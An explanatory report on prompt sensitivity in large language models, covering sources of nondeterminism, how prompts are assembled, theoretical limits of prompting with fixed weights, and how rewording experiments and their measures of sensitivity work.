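# Prompt sensitivity and whether better prompts correct systematic errors in language models

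## What a prompt is, and what it would mean for one to fix an error

A large language model is a program that continues text. Companies build chatbots, coding assistants and customer-service agents on these models, and steer them largely by writing instructions in ordinary language. A prompt is all the text a model receives before it answers, including the instructions, any examples or documents, and the user's question. When a product keeps making the same mistake, the easiest response is to rewrite the instructions, which developers call prompt refinement. The mistake often goes away. But models also change their answers when someone alters a prompt's wording or layout without changing its meaning, which is called prompt sensitivity. This makes it hard to tell whether a new prompt fixed an error or the error just didn't occur in the next few tries.

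### How a model turns a prompt into an answer

Software splits the prompt into tokens, which are short strings of characters. A common word is often a single token, and a rare word is often several. The model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities for the next token. The program picks one token, adds it to the end of the text and repeats the computation until it picks a token that marks the end of the answer. The scores depend on the text so far and on the model's weights, which are numbers (usually billions of them) set during training. Changing the prompt changes the text the model processes but does not change the weights.

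The program usually picks the next token by sampling, which is a random draw weighted by each token's probability. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is, as *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) explains. The program divides every score by the temperature T before converting the scores to probabilities, so a token with score s gets a probability proportional to exp(s/T). If there are only two tokens, with scores of 2 and 1, the higher-scoring one is picked 88% of the time at T = 0.5, 73% at T = 1, and 62% at T = 2. As T approaches zero, the probability of picking the top-scoring token approaches 100%.

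Temperature zero should therefore give the same answer every time, but in practice it does not. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a post by the AI company Thinking Machines, attributes this to the way servers process many users' requests together in batches. Batch size varies with the load, which changes the order in which the chip adds numbers. The order matters because computers round as they add. For example, adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, but subtracting 10²⁰ from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. A small rounding difference can change which of two tokens with nearly equal scores is chosen, and the model then generates the rest of its answer from different text. According to tianpan.co's *Temperature Zero Is Not Determinism* (2026), the company sent one request 1,000 times to the open model Qwen3-235B at temperature zero and got 80 different answers,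 which first diverged at around the 103rd token. After its engineers made the arithmetic independent of batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical.

*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that rounding differences especially affect models that write out long reasoning before they answer, because small early differences can grow into different chains of thought. Developers also can't always choose the temperature. Anthropic's *Migration guide* warns that Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 5 reject any request that sets it to a non-default value. Anyone who tests a prompt on such a model has to run it several times.

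### How instructions, examples and questions become one text

A language model receives the company's rules and the user's question as one sequence of tokens, although a chat product appears to keep them separate. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on training methods, shows how a short script called a chat template joins the pieces. The script writes a marker for the "system" role, followed by the system prompt, which is the standing instructions that a company or developer places before every conversation (some companies call theirs a developer prompt). It then adds a marker for the user, the user's message, and an open marker for the assistant, which makes an answer the likely continuation. The markers are also tokens, and *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) reports that different model families use quite different ones for the same role.

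Worked examples (sample questions with their correct answers) and documents go into the same sequence. The system in *Retrieval-augmented reasoning with lean language models* (2025) inserts the passages it has looked up into the system prompt. When a conversation grows too long, it deletes the oldest exchanges but never the system prompt. A complete prompt can be simple. In *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess*, Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues (2026) started every model from one sentence, "Solve the chess puzzle by finding the single best move", plus rules for formatting the reply. The user message held the position of the pieces and a list of the legal moves, and some later versions of the prompt added solved puzzles.

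An instruction in the system prompt is more text in the sequence. It affects the output only to the extent that training has made the output depend on it, so the model may not follow it.

Most of that dependence comes from post-training. In the first pass of training, a developer adjusts the weights until the model predicts the next token well across a very large body of text. The resulting model can continue almost any text but has no particular tendency to answer questions, and may follow a question with more questions. In post-training, developers typically train the model further on conversations in the chat template that contain good answers. They then have the model produce its own answers, let people or other programs judge them, and adjust the weights to make the preferred kind more likely. The model learns to follow instructions at this stage, and also acquires habits of length,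 tone and refusal. The International AI Safety Report found that capability gains come increasingly from post-training, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*. Habits from post-training are stored in the weights, which an instruction in the prompt does not change. An instruction against a habit can at most make other tokens more probable while it remains in the text.

### Three causes of a wrong answer

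A model may get a question wrong by chance, because of random sampling or rounding, in which case the same prompt will often succeed on the next run. It may also fail because of the prompt's wording, in which case a paraphrase gets the right answer. Or the error may be systematic, meaning it recurs on a recognisable class of inputs and persists across rewordings and repeated runs. Prompt refinement is meant to correct systematic errors. *ReasonBENCH* (2025) found that better prompts, and better code for extracting the answer from the reply, correct systematic errors but do not change the variation between runs.

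Separating the causes takes more runs than most testers do. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) splits the spread in a model's scores into variation between questions and variation from sampling, which requires information about how answers to the same question vary. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) altered the surface form of test questions in many ways but ran each version only once. Some of the changes in answers they counted may be due to chance, so they treat their estimate of the effect of wording as an upper bound.

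To see why the distinction matters, suppose a tester asks a model 100 questions, each in ten wordings with the same meaning, and the model's answers involve no randomness. The model gets 70 questions right in every wording, 20 wrong in every wording, and 10 wrong in five of the ten wordings each. That makes 20 × 10 + 10 × 5 = 250 wrong answers out of 1,000, an average error of 25%. A developer who tries all ten wordings and keeps the best can fix at most the 10 unstable questions, and only if the model gets all 10 right in one wording. That would lower the error to 20%. No choice among these wordings can lower it further, because the model gets the same 20 questions wrong in all of them, and a majority vote across the ten would get them wrong too.

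The total score may not reveal any of this. If every wording misses a different five of the unstable questions, every wording still scores 75% and the model looks steady. This probably explains part of a conflict in the published figures. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam used to compare models, Romanou and colleagues attribute over half of the variance in correctness to changes in surface form. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) attributes 2.7% to wording on the same exam. Romanou and colleagues count flips on individual questions, while Messing estimates how much wording adds to the uncertainty of the average score, where flips in opposite directions cancel. Romanou and colleagues also test typos and stray quotation marks, whereas Messing tests four ordinary variants of the prompt.

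A new instruction could still correct some of the 20 stubborn questions, because it can supply information that the original prompt and its rewordings lack. Suppose that all 20 concern dates in a company's files, and that the model takes 03/04 to mean 4 March where the company means 3 April. No paraphrase of "answer from the files" contains that fact. Adding a sentence stating that the files put the day first might correct 15 of the 20, but it might also cause errors on 4 of the 70 questions that the model used to answer correctly. The error would then fall from 25% to 14%, well below the floor for rewording. Added text also has limits when the weights stay the same, but they differ from the limits of the ten wordings.

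### Why useful prompts are also fragile

In *How Prompts Move Language Model Behavior*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025) varied only the instructions, keeping the model, input and output format constant. In one experiment, three small models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Their judgments shifted measurably depending on which relation the prompt stressed. In the researchers' account, a prompt works by changing how a fixed model interprets its input. They also list earlier findings that irrelevant context, the position of a fact and formatting change the answers.

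Sensitivity to meaningful changes in a prompt and sensitivity to trivial ones are the same property. The probability of the next token depends on the whole sequence before it, and nothing in the sequence marks which tokens carry meaning and which are decoration. A model that ignored small changes in the text would be unaffected by typos, but it would also miss the word "not". Training can teach a model some of the difference, but which tokens matter depends on the task. Extra spaces mean nothing in a history question but can change what a Python program does. Prompt writers also use formatting on purpose, and *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (2026) reports some evidence that putting key instructions in capital letters helped.

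However, the same usefulness can come with more or less fragility. Romanou and colleagues padded prompts with stray characters across six multiple-choice tests. Under the most harmful padding, Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, lost about 22 points on average, while Claude Opus 4.5, a leading model of late 2025, lost about 2. The gap was smaller for word-level noise such as typos, which lowered their scores by roughly 9 and 6 points.

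### Four checks on a claimed fix

A lower error count after a prompt change is, on its own, weak evidence of a fix. To call the change a fix, we would want to know that the error also becomes less frequent on held-out inputs, that the improvement persists when the prompt is reworded and when a different model is used, and that the outputs still meet other requirements.

Held-out inputs are examples that nobody used while writing the prompt. A developer who writes an instruction based on ten failures and reruns the same ten learns little about whether it works on other inputs. Lesort and colleagues split 1,118 chess puzzles in half, ran prompt optimizers (programs that search for a higher-scoring prompt) on one half, and scored the resulting prompts on the other. For Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, the best of six optimizers raised the share of puzzles solved from 26.3% to 33.9%. For GPT-5.6 Luna,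 none raised the average, and one that inserts solved examples lowered it from 31.7% to 23.2%. But when three of the improved models played short stretches of chess against a strong engine, the average quality of their moves showed no statistically significant gain. A held-out test supports claims about the kind of input it contains, so a company whose customers write in fragments and slang needs to include messages like theirs in the test.

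Testing several wordings of a prompt guards against mistaking a lucky wording for a real improvement. In the example of the 100 questions, a developer who moves from a typical wording to the best one can gain five points without telling the model anything new, and may lose them at the next edit. It is sounder to run several versions of both the old and new prompts, each more than once, and test whether the two groups' scores differ. The four equivalent prompts that Messing tried on MMLU scored between 83.9% and 85.3%, so if a rewrite gains one point on that exam, an equivalent wording could have produced the same gain.

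An instruction can also fix the error it targets but cause others, which software engineers call a regression. In the chess study, the best optimizer for Qwen3.8 27B raised the model's overall score but lowered its score by 0.8 points on puzzles in one band of moderate difficulty. A prompt can also change the form an error takes. In *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life*, prompts from an optimizer reduced wrong answers on the basic test set largely because the model declined to answer more often. That may be an improvement, depending on what the product is for, but a count of wrong answers alone would not show it. Accuracy fell on a second test set.

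The evidence on whether a prompt tuned for one model helps another is mixed, and more of it is discouraging. Lesort and colleagues moved prompts between models in 49 pairings, of which 31 improved, 16 got worse and 2 stayed level. The prompt with the largest gain on its own model, Flash Lite, harmed five of the seven others, while a prompt tuned for Jev, a weak model, helped all seven others. They had picked each prompt by its score on the test half, so those puzzles were no longer strictly held out. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) tested every pairing of eleven models on logical inference and found an average change of −1.4% when a model received another's optimized system prompt. In *APO-DD* (2026), which concerns sorting chat messages into separate conversations, some prompts tuned on Qwen3.5-9B did worse on Gemma-4-12B than the short prompt the optimizer had started from. In *When Your LLM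 Reaches End-of-Life*, however, a prompt tuned for Claude 3 Haiku, a 2024 model, worked so well on Amazon's Nova 2 Lite that neither manual nor automatic adaptation clearly beat it.

Vendors warn against reusing old prompts even when customers move between the vendor's own models. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.5* recommends "a fresh baseline" over carrying every old instruction across, because instructions that kept earlier models on track can add noise. Anthropic tells customers to delete requests for self-checking when they move to Claude Opus 5, because it checks its work unprompted and does so excessively when told to. According to Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5*, workarounds for misread charts may also have become unnecessary. The guides give no measurements for this advice, but vendors have every reason to make upgrades sound easy, so their warnings deserve some weight. A company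 that plans to stay on one model can use a prompt that works only on that model, provided that it repeats the other checks when the vendor retires the model.

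## Theory: what a prompt can change in a model whose weights are fixed

Adding a sentence to a prompt can correct errors that no rewording corrects, but the weights still determine what that sentence does. Several research groups have tried to work out mathematically how far a prompt can change a model's behaviour. Their proofs concern simplified models, and most of their experiments use very small ones, partly because a small network's output can be compared with an exact solution.

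### A prompt as evidence about the task

In *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025) treat a language model as a program that infers what kind of text it is continuing. Training text comes from many kinds of source, such as recipes, court rulings and Python programs. They call each source a task, by which they mean a probability distribution over sequences of tokens. In training, the network has to predict each next token without a label for the source. It makes the smallest average error if it works out from the text so far which sources are likely and predicts accordingly. A network that does this perfectly is a Bayesian predictor, and it follows two formulas:

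P(next token | text) = Σ P(next token | task, text) × P(task | text), summed over all tasks

P(task | text) ∝ P(task) × P(text | task)

The prior probability of a task, P(task), reflects how common the task was in training. A prompt changes how probable each task is, but it cannot add new tasks or change the predictions for each one.

An ideal prompt exists if the target is a single task with a prior probability above zero. Some sufficiently long prompt will then bring that task's probability close to 1, and the model will predict about as well as possible. The company files that put the day before the month probably meet this condition, because the training text of any large model contains dates in both orders. One sentence can therefore be enough to favour one order.

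Genewein and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested the account on coin flips written as ones and zeros. They trained two small networks on sequences of 100 flips: a transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, and an LSTM, an older design. Each sequence came from a new coin, whose probability of producing a one (its bias) was equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. After k ones in n flips, the exact Bayesian predictor for such data gives a probability of (k + 1)/(n + 2) that the next flip is a one.

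Suppose the target is a coin with a bias of 0.2. A prefix of 10 flips with 2 ones gives a prediction of 3/12 = 0.25, and a prefix of 100 flips with 20 ones gives 21/102 = 0.206. A prefix of three zeros gives exactly 1/5 = 0.2, but it is a worse prompt than the 100-flip prefix because it contains too little evidence to keep later predictions near 0.2. If the next flip is a one, the prediction rises to 2/6 = 0.33, whereas after the 100-flip prefix it rises only to 22/103 = 0.214.

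None of the 64 possible six-token prefixes made the networks optimal on this coin, but a soft prompt of the same length did. A network converts each token into a list of numbers, called a vector, before processing it. A soft prompt consists of vectors that an optimization procedure chooses freely, so they need not match any token in the vocabulary. The six vectors carried more information about the coin than any six flips could. People typing into a chat product can't use soft prompts because they can only enter tokens.

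### Mixtures and new tasks

The condition fails if the target is a mixture of tasks. Suppose each sequence comes from a coin whose probability of landing on one is either 0.2 or 0.8, with equal chances. The correct probability of a one on the first flip is 0.5. If that flip is a one, the 0.8 coin becomes four times as likely as the other, so the correct probability for the second flip is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. With a prefix of five ones and five zeros, the model correctly predicts 0.5 for the first flip, but if that flip is a one, it predicts only 7/13 ≈ 0.54 for the second. A longer balanced prefix increases the error, and with 50 of each the second prediction is 0.505.

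The predictor would need a distribution over biases with peaks at 0.2 and 0.8 and little in between. If all biases are equally likely beforehand, then after k ones in n flips the probability of a bias θ is proportional to θᵏ(1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ᵏ. This curve has a single peak at k/n, which narrows as n grows, so no sequence of ones and zeros can produce two peaks. A prefix with equal numbers of ones and zeros puts the peak at 0.5, which is neither coin's bias.

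In the experiment, soft prompts improved the predictions for the two-coin target but did not make them optimal, even with 25 vectors instead of six. Full retraining made the predictions optimal on both networks. LoRA, a less resource-intensive method that adds small trainable matrices to the existing weights, also did so on the transformer. Changing the weights makes the network worse at the original range of coins, so its owner has to keep a copy of the old weights.

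The coin result has exceptions. If the training data had come from only two coins, with biases of 1/3 and 2/3, a balanced prefix would leave both equally likely, as required. A mixture that occurs in training as a task of its own also counts as a single task, and language probably contains many such mixtures. For example, people write about archives in which some files put the day first and others the month, and a prompt can describe such an archive in a sentence. So a language model may still be able to keep two possibilities open, but the coin result suggests that a balanced set of examples may be a poor way to ask for this.

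The other case where the condition fails is a substantially new task. If P(task) is zero, then P(task) × P(text | task) is zero for every text, and no prompt can raise it. For example, because the coin predictor learned only from independent flips, it can't learn from a prompt that 0 and 1 alternate. After every complete pair, it still gives each outcome of the next flip a probability of exactly 0.5, however long the pattern has run. A coin whose bias never came up in training is not new in this sense, because the predictor's formula already covers it.

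The limits of prompting are hard to identify in large models because their training distribution is known only implicitly and they can combine skills in ways that a coin predictor cannot. Genewein and colleagues cite earlier experiments by Petrov and colleagues in which tuned prefixes drew out skills that a model already had but did not teach it new ones.

### Why the best prompt can look wrong

Typical examples of a behaviour are not always the best prompt for it. *Why Is Prompting Hard?* (Wenliang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2026) tested this on similar coin predictors by trying every possible prompt up to a maximum length. In one case, the training data came from two coins, with biases of 0.2 and 0.7, and the target was the 0.7 coin. The natural prompt would be ten flips with seven ones. Each one multiplies the odds in favour of the 0.7 coin by 3.5 (0.7/0.2), and each zero multiplies them by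 0.375 (0.3/0.8). The natural prompt therefore gives odds of about 339 to 1, while ten ones in a row give about 276,000 to 1.

So the best prompt is a string of ten ones, although the target coin produces that less than 3% of the time. If the training data had covered all biases equally, the same prompt would have worked badly, because the prediction would have been 11/12 ≈ 0.92. The best prompt depends on the training data, and users of commercial models don't know what was in it.

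Wenliang and colleagues also found that searching on a sample of the task often fails to identify the best prompt. With prompts of up to ten tokens, the search on a transformer was unreliable even with large samples. Many prompts scored almost equally well, so the winner depended on which sequences were in the sample. This does little harm to performance, but it is a problem for anyone who studies the winning prompt to learn why it works.

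Another experiment used a gambling game with two slot machines. The researchers trained networks on the moves of players of all skill levels, then looked for the eight-move prompt that led to the highest winnings. The best prompts showed a player who hardly explored and mostly stayed with the machine that paid more, and they worked better than an expert's moves. The reason is probably the same as in the coin result: an expert who is still trying out both machines can look like a weak player, so the expert's moves are weak evidence of skill.

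The researchers then tested language models on film reviews. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025, wrote many prompts intended to elicit positive or negative reviews, and the researchers measured how well smaller models predicted real reviews after each prompt. The tone of the best prompt did not always match the tone of the reviews. The search rarely identified the best prompt with 250 reviews, and needed about 1,700 to identify it half the time. According to the paper, prompt searches on large models typically use batches of about 200 examples.

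### The difficulty of the search, and the effect of length

The researchers in the coin experiments could try every prompt. *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examines how hard it is in general to find a prompt that works. The prompt must consist of ordinary tokens, stay within a length limit and make a given transformer assign high enough probability to the correct answers to a list of questions. Checking a proposed prompt is easy because it only requires running the model, but finding one is NP-hard. The proof uses 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of conditions with three terms each. It converts any such list into a transformer and a question for which a working prompt exists exactly when the list has a solution. An efficient method that always found a working prompt would therefore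 also solve 3-SAT efficiently, and no known algorithm solves every case of 3-SAT in polynomial time.

This is a worst-case statement. The coin experiments suggest that good prompts can be plentiful even when the best one is hard to identify. A prompt optimizer may therefore still be useful, though it generally cannot show that no better prompt exists.

Yu and colleagues also prove limits that depend on length. A transformer combines information from earlier tokens through attention, which is a weighted average. As an answer gets longer, a fixed prompt makes up a smaller share of the text being averaged. If the prompt is much shorter than the answer, its average effect per token of the answer approaches zero. So a short prompt such as "You are a mathematician" probably won't enable a model to write a long proof that it cannot write unaided.

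There are also too few short prompts to produce every possible answer. With a vocabulary of ten tokens, there are 1,110 prompts of one to three tokens but 100,000 possible answers of five tokens. If the model always picks the most probable token, each prompt produces one answer to a given question, so these prompts can't produce most of the answers.

When the prompt is much longer than the question and answer, the question has little influence on the output. The model then gives the same answer, with high probability, to any two questions that have the same length and the same last token. This is also why text prompts cannot solve every task. For some pairs of questions, any transformer's outputs become more alike as the prompt grows. If the required answers can be arbitrarily long, no prompt of polynomial length can always produce both answers. Prompts whose length is proportional to the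 answer's can avoid the problems of very short and very long prompts, though the proof covers only some transformers.

How much this matters at practical lengths is unclear, because the thresholds depend on the model. Attention is rarely an even average. Its weights come from a softmax, so if one prompt token scores 10 points higher than each of 10,000 other tokens, it gets e¹⁰/(e¹⁰ + 10,000) ≈ 69% of the total weight. With a million other tokens, it gets about 2%. A trained model could therefore keep following a short instruction through a fairly long answer.

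A small test used 90 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. The table shows how many problems each of four open models solved in one attempt.

| Prompt | Qwen 7B | Qwen 14B | Llama 70B | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 19 | 30 | 59 |
| Request for a strict step-by-step proof | 12 | 19 | 30 | 59 |
| Hint for the problem at hand | 42 | 72 | 75 | 84 |
| Hints for all 90 problems | 30 | 61 | 59 | 77 |

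The short request did not change the scores, although it tended to move the first mistake later in the answer. The ties are surprisingly exact for models that sample their answers. The hints helped a great deal, but Yu and colleagues had made them by condensing the solutions, so their success shows the value of having the key idea more than that of a particular length. The last row is better evidence about length, because the long prompt still contained the right hint and every model did worse with it. Even so, all four solved many more problems with the long prompt than without hints, so the extra text did not stop them from attending to the question.

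Length also affects whether a prompt that works on the examples used to choose it will work on others. Yu and colleagues consider all prompts of up to L tokens from a vocabulary of T, tested on N examples. With probability 1 − δ, the success rate on the examples differs from the true success rate by at most

(√(8L ln(T + 1)) + √(½ ln(1/δ))) / √N.

For 100-token prompts, a vocabulary of 100,000 and δ = 0.05, it takes about 945,000 examples to guarantee a difference of no more than 10 percentage points. The number is this large partly because the formula's constants are loose and partly because the formula has to cover a search that could pick any of roughly 10⁵⁰⁰ prompts. Still, in the worst case, the number of examples must grow in proportion to the length of the prompt. A long enough prompt can carry information about which examples were in the sample, which is one way an optimizer can overfit.

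The same 10-point guarantee is much easier to get when a developer compares only a few prompts. If the developer writes ten prompts without looking at the test examples, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, gives the guarantee for all ten with about 300 examples.

### Why prompting can be universal and limited at once

In *Ask, and It Shall Be Given*, Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2024) prove that prompting is Turing-complete, meaning that a single transformer with fixed weights can compute anything a computer can, given the right prompt. Their prompt is a program made of simple instructions for moving along two tapes, reading and writing zeros and ones, and jumping to other instructions. The transformer carries out one instruction at a time and records each step in its output. It recovers the contents of the tapes by looking back through this record, and writes out the answer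 when the program halts.

The results are compatible because they concern different transformers. Qiu and colleagues first choose weights that make the network execute programs, then vary the prompt. A company that buys access to a language model gets weights that someone else set for another purpose, and there is no reason to expect such a model to execute an arbitrary program correctly from its prompt.

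That does not quite settle the matter, because the proof that text prompts cannot solve every task covers every transformer of the kind Yu and colleagues define, including specially built ones. The construction by Qiu and colleagues falls outside that definition. It uses exact arithmetic and hardmax, an idealized form of attention that puts all the weight on the highest-scoring token, so an instruction's influence does not weaken with distance. It can also write as many intermediate steps as it needs before the answer, whereas Yu and colleagues require the answer to come directly after the question.

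An earlier paper, *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* (Wang, Chauhan and colleagues, 2023), constructs a transformer that soft prompts can steer to approximate any function in a broad class. It also shows that, under mild assumptions, for single-layer transformers with given weights there are small datasets that no prompt of any length can make them reproduce. This limit applies to text prompts too, since soft prompts can do everything that text prompts can.

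How much a soft prompt can do depends heavily on the network's design and on how freely the prompt's vectors can be chosen. Hsu and Lai (2026), in *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers*, prove that suitable soft prompts can make even a one-layer attention network with random weights approximate a wide range of functions. The prompt then holds the information that training would normally put in the weights. A text prompt cannot do this because it relies on what the network has learned to do with words.

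### Why a change of wording changes the answer

The Bayesian account offers one explanation of prompt sensitivity. Two wordings with the same meaning can be typical of different sources, so they are different evidence about the task. Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, offer another, based on the numbers inside the network. At each layer, a transformer computes a vector for each token, called a hidden state. Liu and Chu treat the log probability of the correct next token as a function of the hidden state h. If a rewording changes the state by Δh, a first-order Taylor expansion, which replaces the function with a straight-line approximation, gives

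change in log probability ≈ gradient · Δh.

The gradient measures how steeply the log probability changes in each direction. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the size of the change is at most the length of the gradient times the length of Δh. For example, if the gradient is (3, 4), which has length 5, and Δh has length 0.5, the bound is 2.5. If Δh is (0.3, 0.4), it points the same way as the gradient and the log probability changes by the full 2.5, which makes the token about 12 times as likely. If Δh is (0.4, −0.3), the bound is the same but the change is zero, so a large bound does not imply a large change in the answer.

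A network could keep the bound small by giving prompts with the same meaning similar hidden states. Liu and Chu found that an image classifier similarly brings pictures of the same kind of object closer together over most of its layers, but the language models they tested did not do this with equivalent prompts. In Llama 3.2 3B, a small model from 2024, the distance between equivalent prompts grew from almost 0 in the early layers to about 70 in the late ones. The gradient shrank, but not enough to stop the bound from rising. Within each family of models, those with a higher average bound also tended to be more sensitive to prompts on an existing measure.

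Typos moved the hidden states further than stray spaces and punctuation did, and paraphrases moved them least. Liu and Chu attribute this to tokenization, because a misspelled word breaks into different tokens. They also found that in nearly all the models, the template around a question explained more of the variation in the next token's score than the question did. This makes sense because the template largely determines what sort of token should come next.

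The explanation is open to doubt. A straight-line approximation is reliable only for small changes, and a distance of 70 may not be small. Liu and Chu scaled the image classifier's vectors to the same length before comparing them, but the distance of 70 must be between unscaled vectors. Hidden states usually get longer in later layers, so some of the growth in distance may be unrelated to meaning. Liu and Chu also found that sensitivity fell when they forced the hidden states of two equivalent prompts to be equal at one layer, but this was to be expected because the later layers then received much the same input.

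Distance may also be a poor guide to behaviour. *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior* (2026) found that an instruction shifts the hidden states of the text after it by a common amount, and also rotates and stretches them somewhat. The shift accounted for most of the movement, but the smaller changes had a disproportionate effect on the model's behaviour. Two prompts could therefore be far apart and still lead to the same answer.

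### From idealized predictors to large models

Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that limited data, imperfect training and unfamiliar inputs can make a real model depart from the Bayesian ideal. They argue that models should approach this ideal as they improve, and that limits which hold even for an ideal predictor should hold at any scale. The second claim does not strictly follow, because an imperfect network may respond to unusual inputs in ways an ideal one would not. In their experiments, a soft prompt brought an untrained transformer surprisingly close to the best possible performance on the two-coin target, although its predictions soon got worse beyond the sequence length used for tuning.

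Post-training is a bigger complication, because the argument for the Bayesian account assumes that training rewards accurate prediction of text, while post-training often rewards preferred answers instead. One could still treat a trained habit as a task with a high prior probability. If the habit starts out 1,000 times as likely as the alternative, and an instruction favours the alternative by 100 to 1, the habit remains ten times as likely. In this view, a clearer or repeated instruction might eventually outweigh the habit, but the theory doesn't guarantee that post-trained models weigh instructions and habits this way.

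Some researchers apply the Bayesian account to large models. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025), for instance, describes a model's output as the result of inference over hidden concepts. But *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) points out that the mathematical results hold under specific assumptions, and that no theorem shows that arbitrary natural-language prompts work this way. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) tested how language models revise stated probabilities given new evidence and found that they generally violated Bayes' rule. The test measured explicit reasoning about probabilities, and a model could fail it even if its next-token predictions roughly followed the Bayesian account. Still, the result means that the exact numbers from the coin examples should not be expected to hold for large models.

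The theory suggests two possible reasons why a developer's prompt keeps failing. The prompt may give too little evidence for the right behaviour, or the model may not have that behaviour to draw on. More or better text can help in the first case, but the second requires different weights or a different model. It is hard to tell which case applies without knowing the training distribution. Several failed prompts don't show that the model lacks the behaviour, since the best prompt may be one that nobody would think to try.

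## Rewording experiments: how prompt sensitivity is measured

Rewording experiments measure prompt sensitivity by running several prompts that mean the same thing on the same questions, which have known answers, and comparing the results. For example, *Measuring the Microtask Eligibility Gap* (2026) tested each small model on the same data, with the same sampling settings, under four phrasings of the instructions, and reported the lowest and highest score for each task.

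Researchers can reword either the instruction that all the questions share or each question separately. If they reword the shared instruction, they can compare the model's accuracy under each wording. If they paraphrase each question separately, the third paraphrase of one question doesn't correspond to the third paraphrase of another, so they can only compare answers question by question. A developer writing a system prompt needs to know how sensitive the model is to the shared instruction. Sensitivity to the wording of individual questions matters more to users, who each phrase requests in their own way.

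### What researchers change

The smallest changes affect only layout, such as separators, spaces and capital letters. *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025) varied only the character separating the worked examples in a prompt, trying 30 characters such as commas and hashtags. The choice of character could put any of the tested models in first place.

Paraphrases change the words or the grammar. *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (2026) sorts them by linguistic type, including vocabulary, syntax and word forms, to find out which changes affect models most. Other experiments reorder the worked examples or the options in a multiple-choice question. NVIDIA's *SCORE Leaderboard* moves the options so that the correct one is always A, then always B, and so on, which shows whether a model favours a particular letter. *POSIX* (Chatterjee,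 Bhatia and colleagues, 2024) imitates typing errors by inserting, dropping, swapping or mistyping letters in up to eight tokens of a question.

Some experiments change the tone of the prompt. *The Butterfly Effect of Altering Prompts* (2024) added greetings, thanks and offers of a tip. On a set of mathematics questions, offering a $10 tip changed 205 of a Llama model's answers, but adding a single space at the start of the prompt changed 174. On a sarcasm test the numbers were 111 and 39, so the offer had a much larger effect there than a trivial edit. An offer of money also adds new content to the prompt, so it is not strictly a rewording.

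### Checking that the meaning stays the same

A model should change its answer if a paraphrase changes the question. *Benchmarking Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models* (Razavi, Soltangheis and colleagues, 2025) includes an example in which the model was asked at which city the Blue and White Niles meet, and it correctly answered Khartoum. When the prompt asked for the "geographical location" instead, the model named the confluence in Sudan, and the researchers counted this as a failure caused by slight rewording. But the reworded question doesn't ask for a city, so the confluence is a reasonable answer.

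*Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023) largely avoids this problem by changing only layout. Researchers who use paraphrases have to check them. For *State of What Art?* (Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues, 2024), a language model wrote about 5,000 paraphrased instructions, and an annotator judged 90% of them valid for one group of tasks and 84% for another. A second annotator read a sample and agreed with the first 95% and 92% of the time for the two groups. Two people who approve nearly everything will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.77 and 0.49. Annotators for *ProSA* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found that between 88% and 92% of the rewritten prompts kept their meaning.

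Newer studies filter more strictly. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) dropped a paraphrase if either of two judges objected to it on any criterion, then ran each of the rest four times. It found no statistically reliable change in the behaviour it studied, but warns that other rewordings might still have an effect. Strict filters may also remove the more heavily reworded paraphrases, which would make models look steadier than they are with real users. In *Revealing what benchmark scores hide*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had people check 1,072 pairs of questions, and the checkers agreed with the automatic filter on 97% to 98% of them. A few bad paraphrases may therefore remain, so even a model that responded only to meaning might not score exactly zero for sensitivity.

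### The measures, on one small example

Suppose a model sorts customer messages into four classes: billing (B), delivery (D), returns (R) and technical problems (T). A developer tests the model on five messages, using four wordings of the instruction.

| Message | Correct class | Wording 1 | Wording 2 | Wording 3 | Wording 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B | B | B | D | D |
| 2 | B | D | D | B | B |
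| 3 | D | D | D | D | D |
| 4 | D | B | R | T | T |
| 5 | R | R | R | R | R |
| Accuracy | | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |

The simplest measure is the spread, which is the accuracy of the best wording minus that of the worst. Here it is zero, although three of the five messages changed class. The standard deviation across wordings is also zero. For m wordings with accuracies a₁ to aₘ and mean ā, it is

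√(Σ (aᵢ − ā)² / m).

The two measures differ when accuracy does vary. If 19 wordings score 80% and one scores 40%, the spread is 40 points and the standard deviation is 8.7 points. If ten score 80% and ten score 40%, the spread is still 40 points, but the standard deviation is 20 points.

The spread also tends to grow with the number of wordings, because each new one may be the best or worst so far. Some of the spread can be due to chance. If ten wordings all have a true accuracy of 70% and a researcher tests each on a different random sample of 100 questions, the gap between the best and worst scores will average about 14 points. Using the same questions for every wording reduces this problem.

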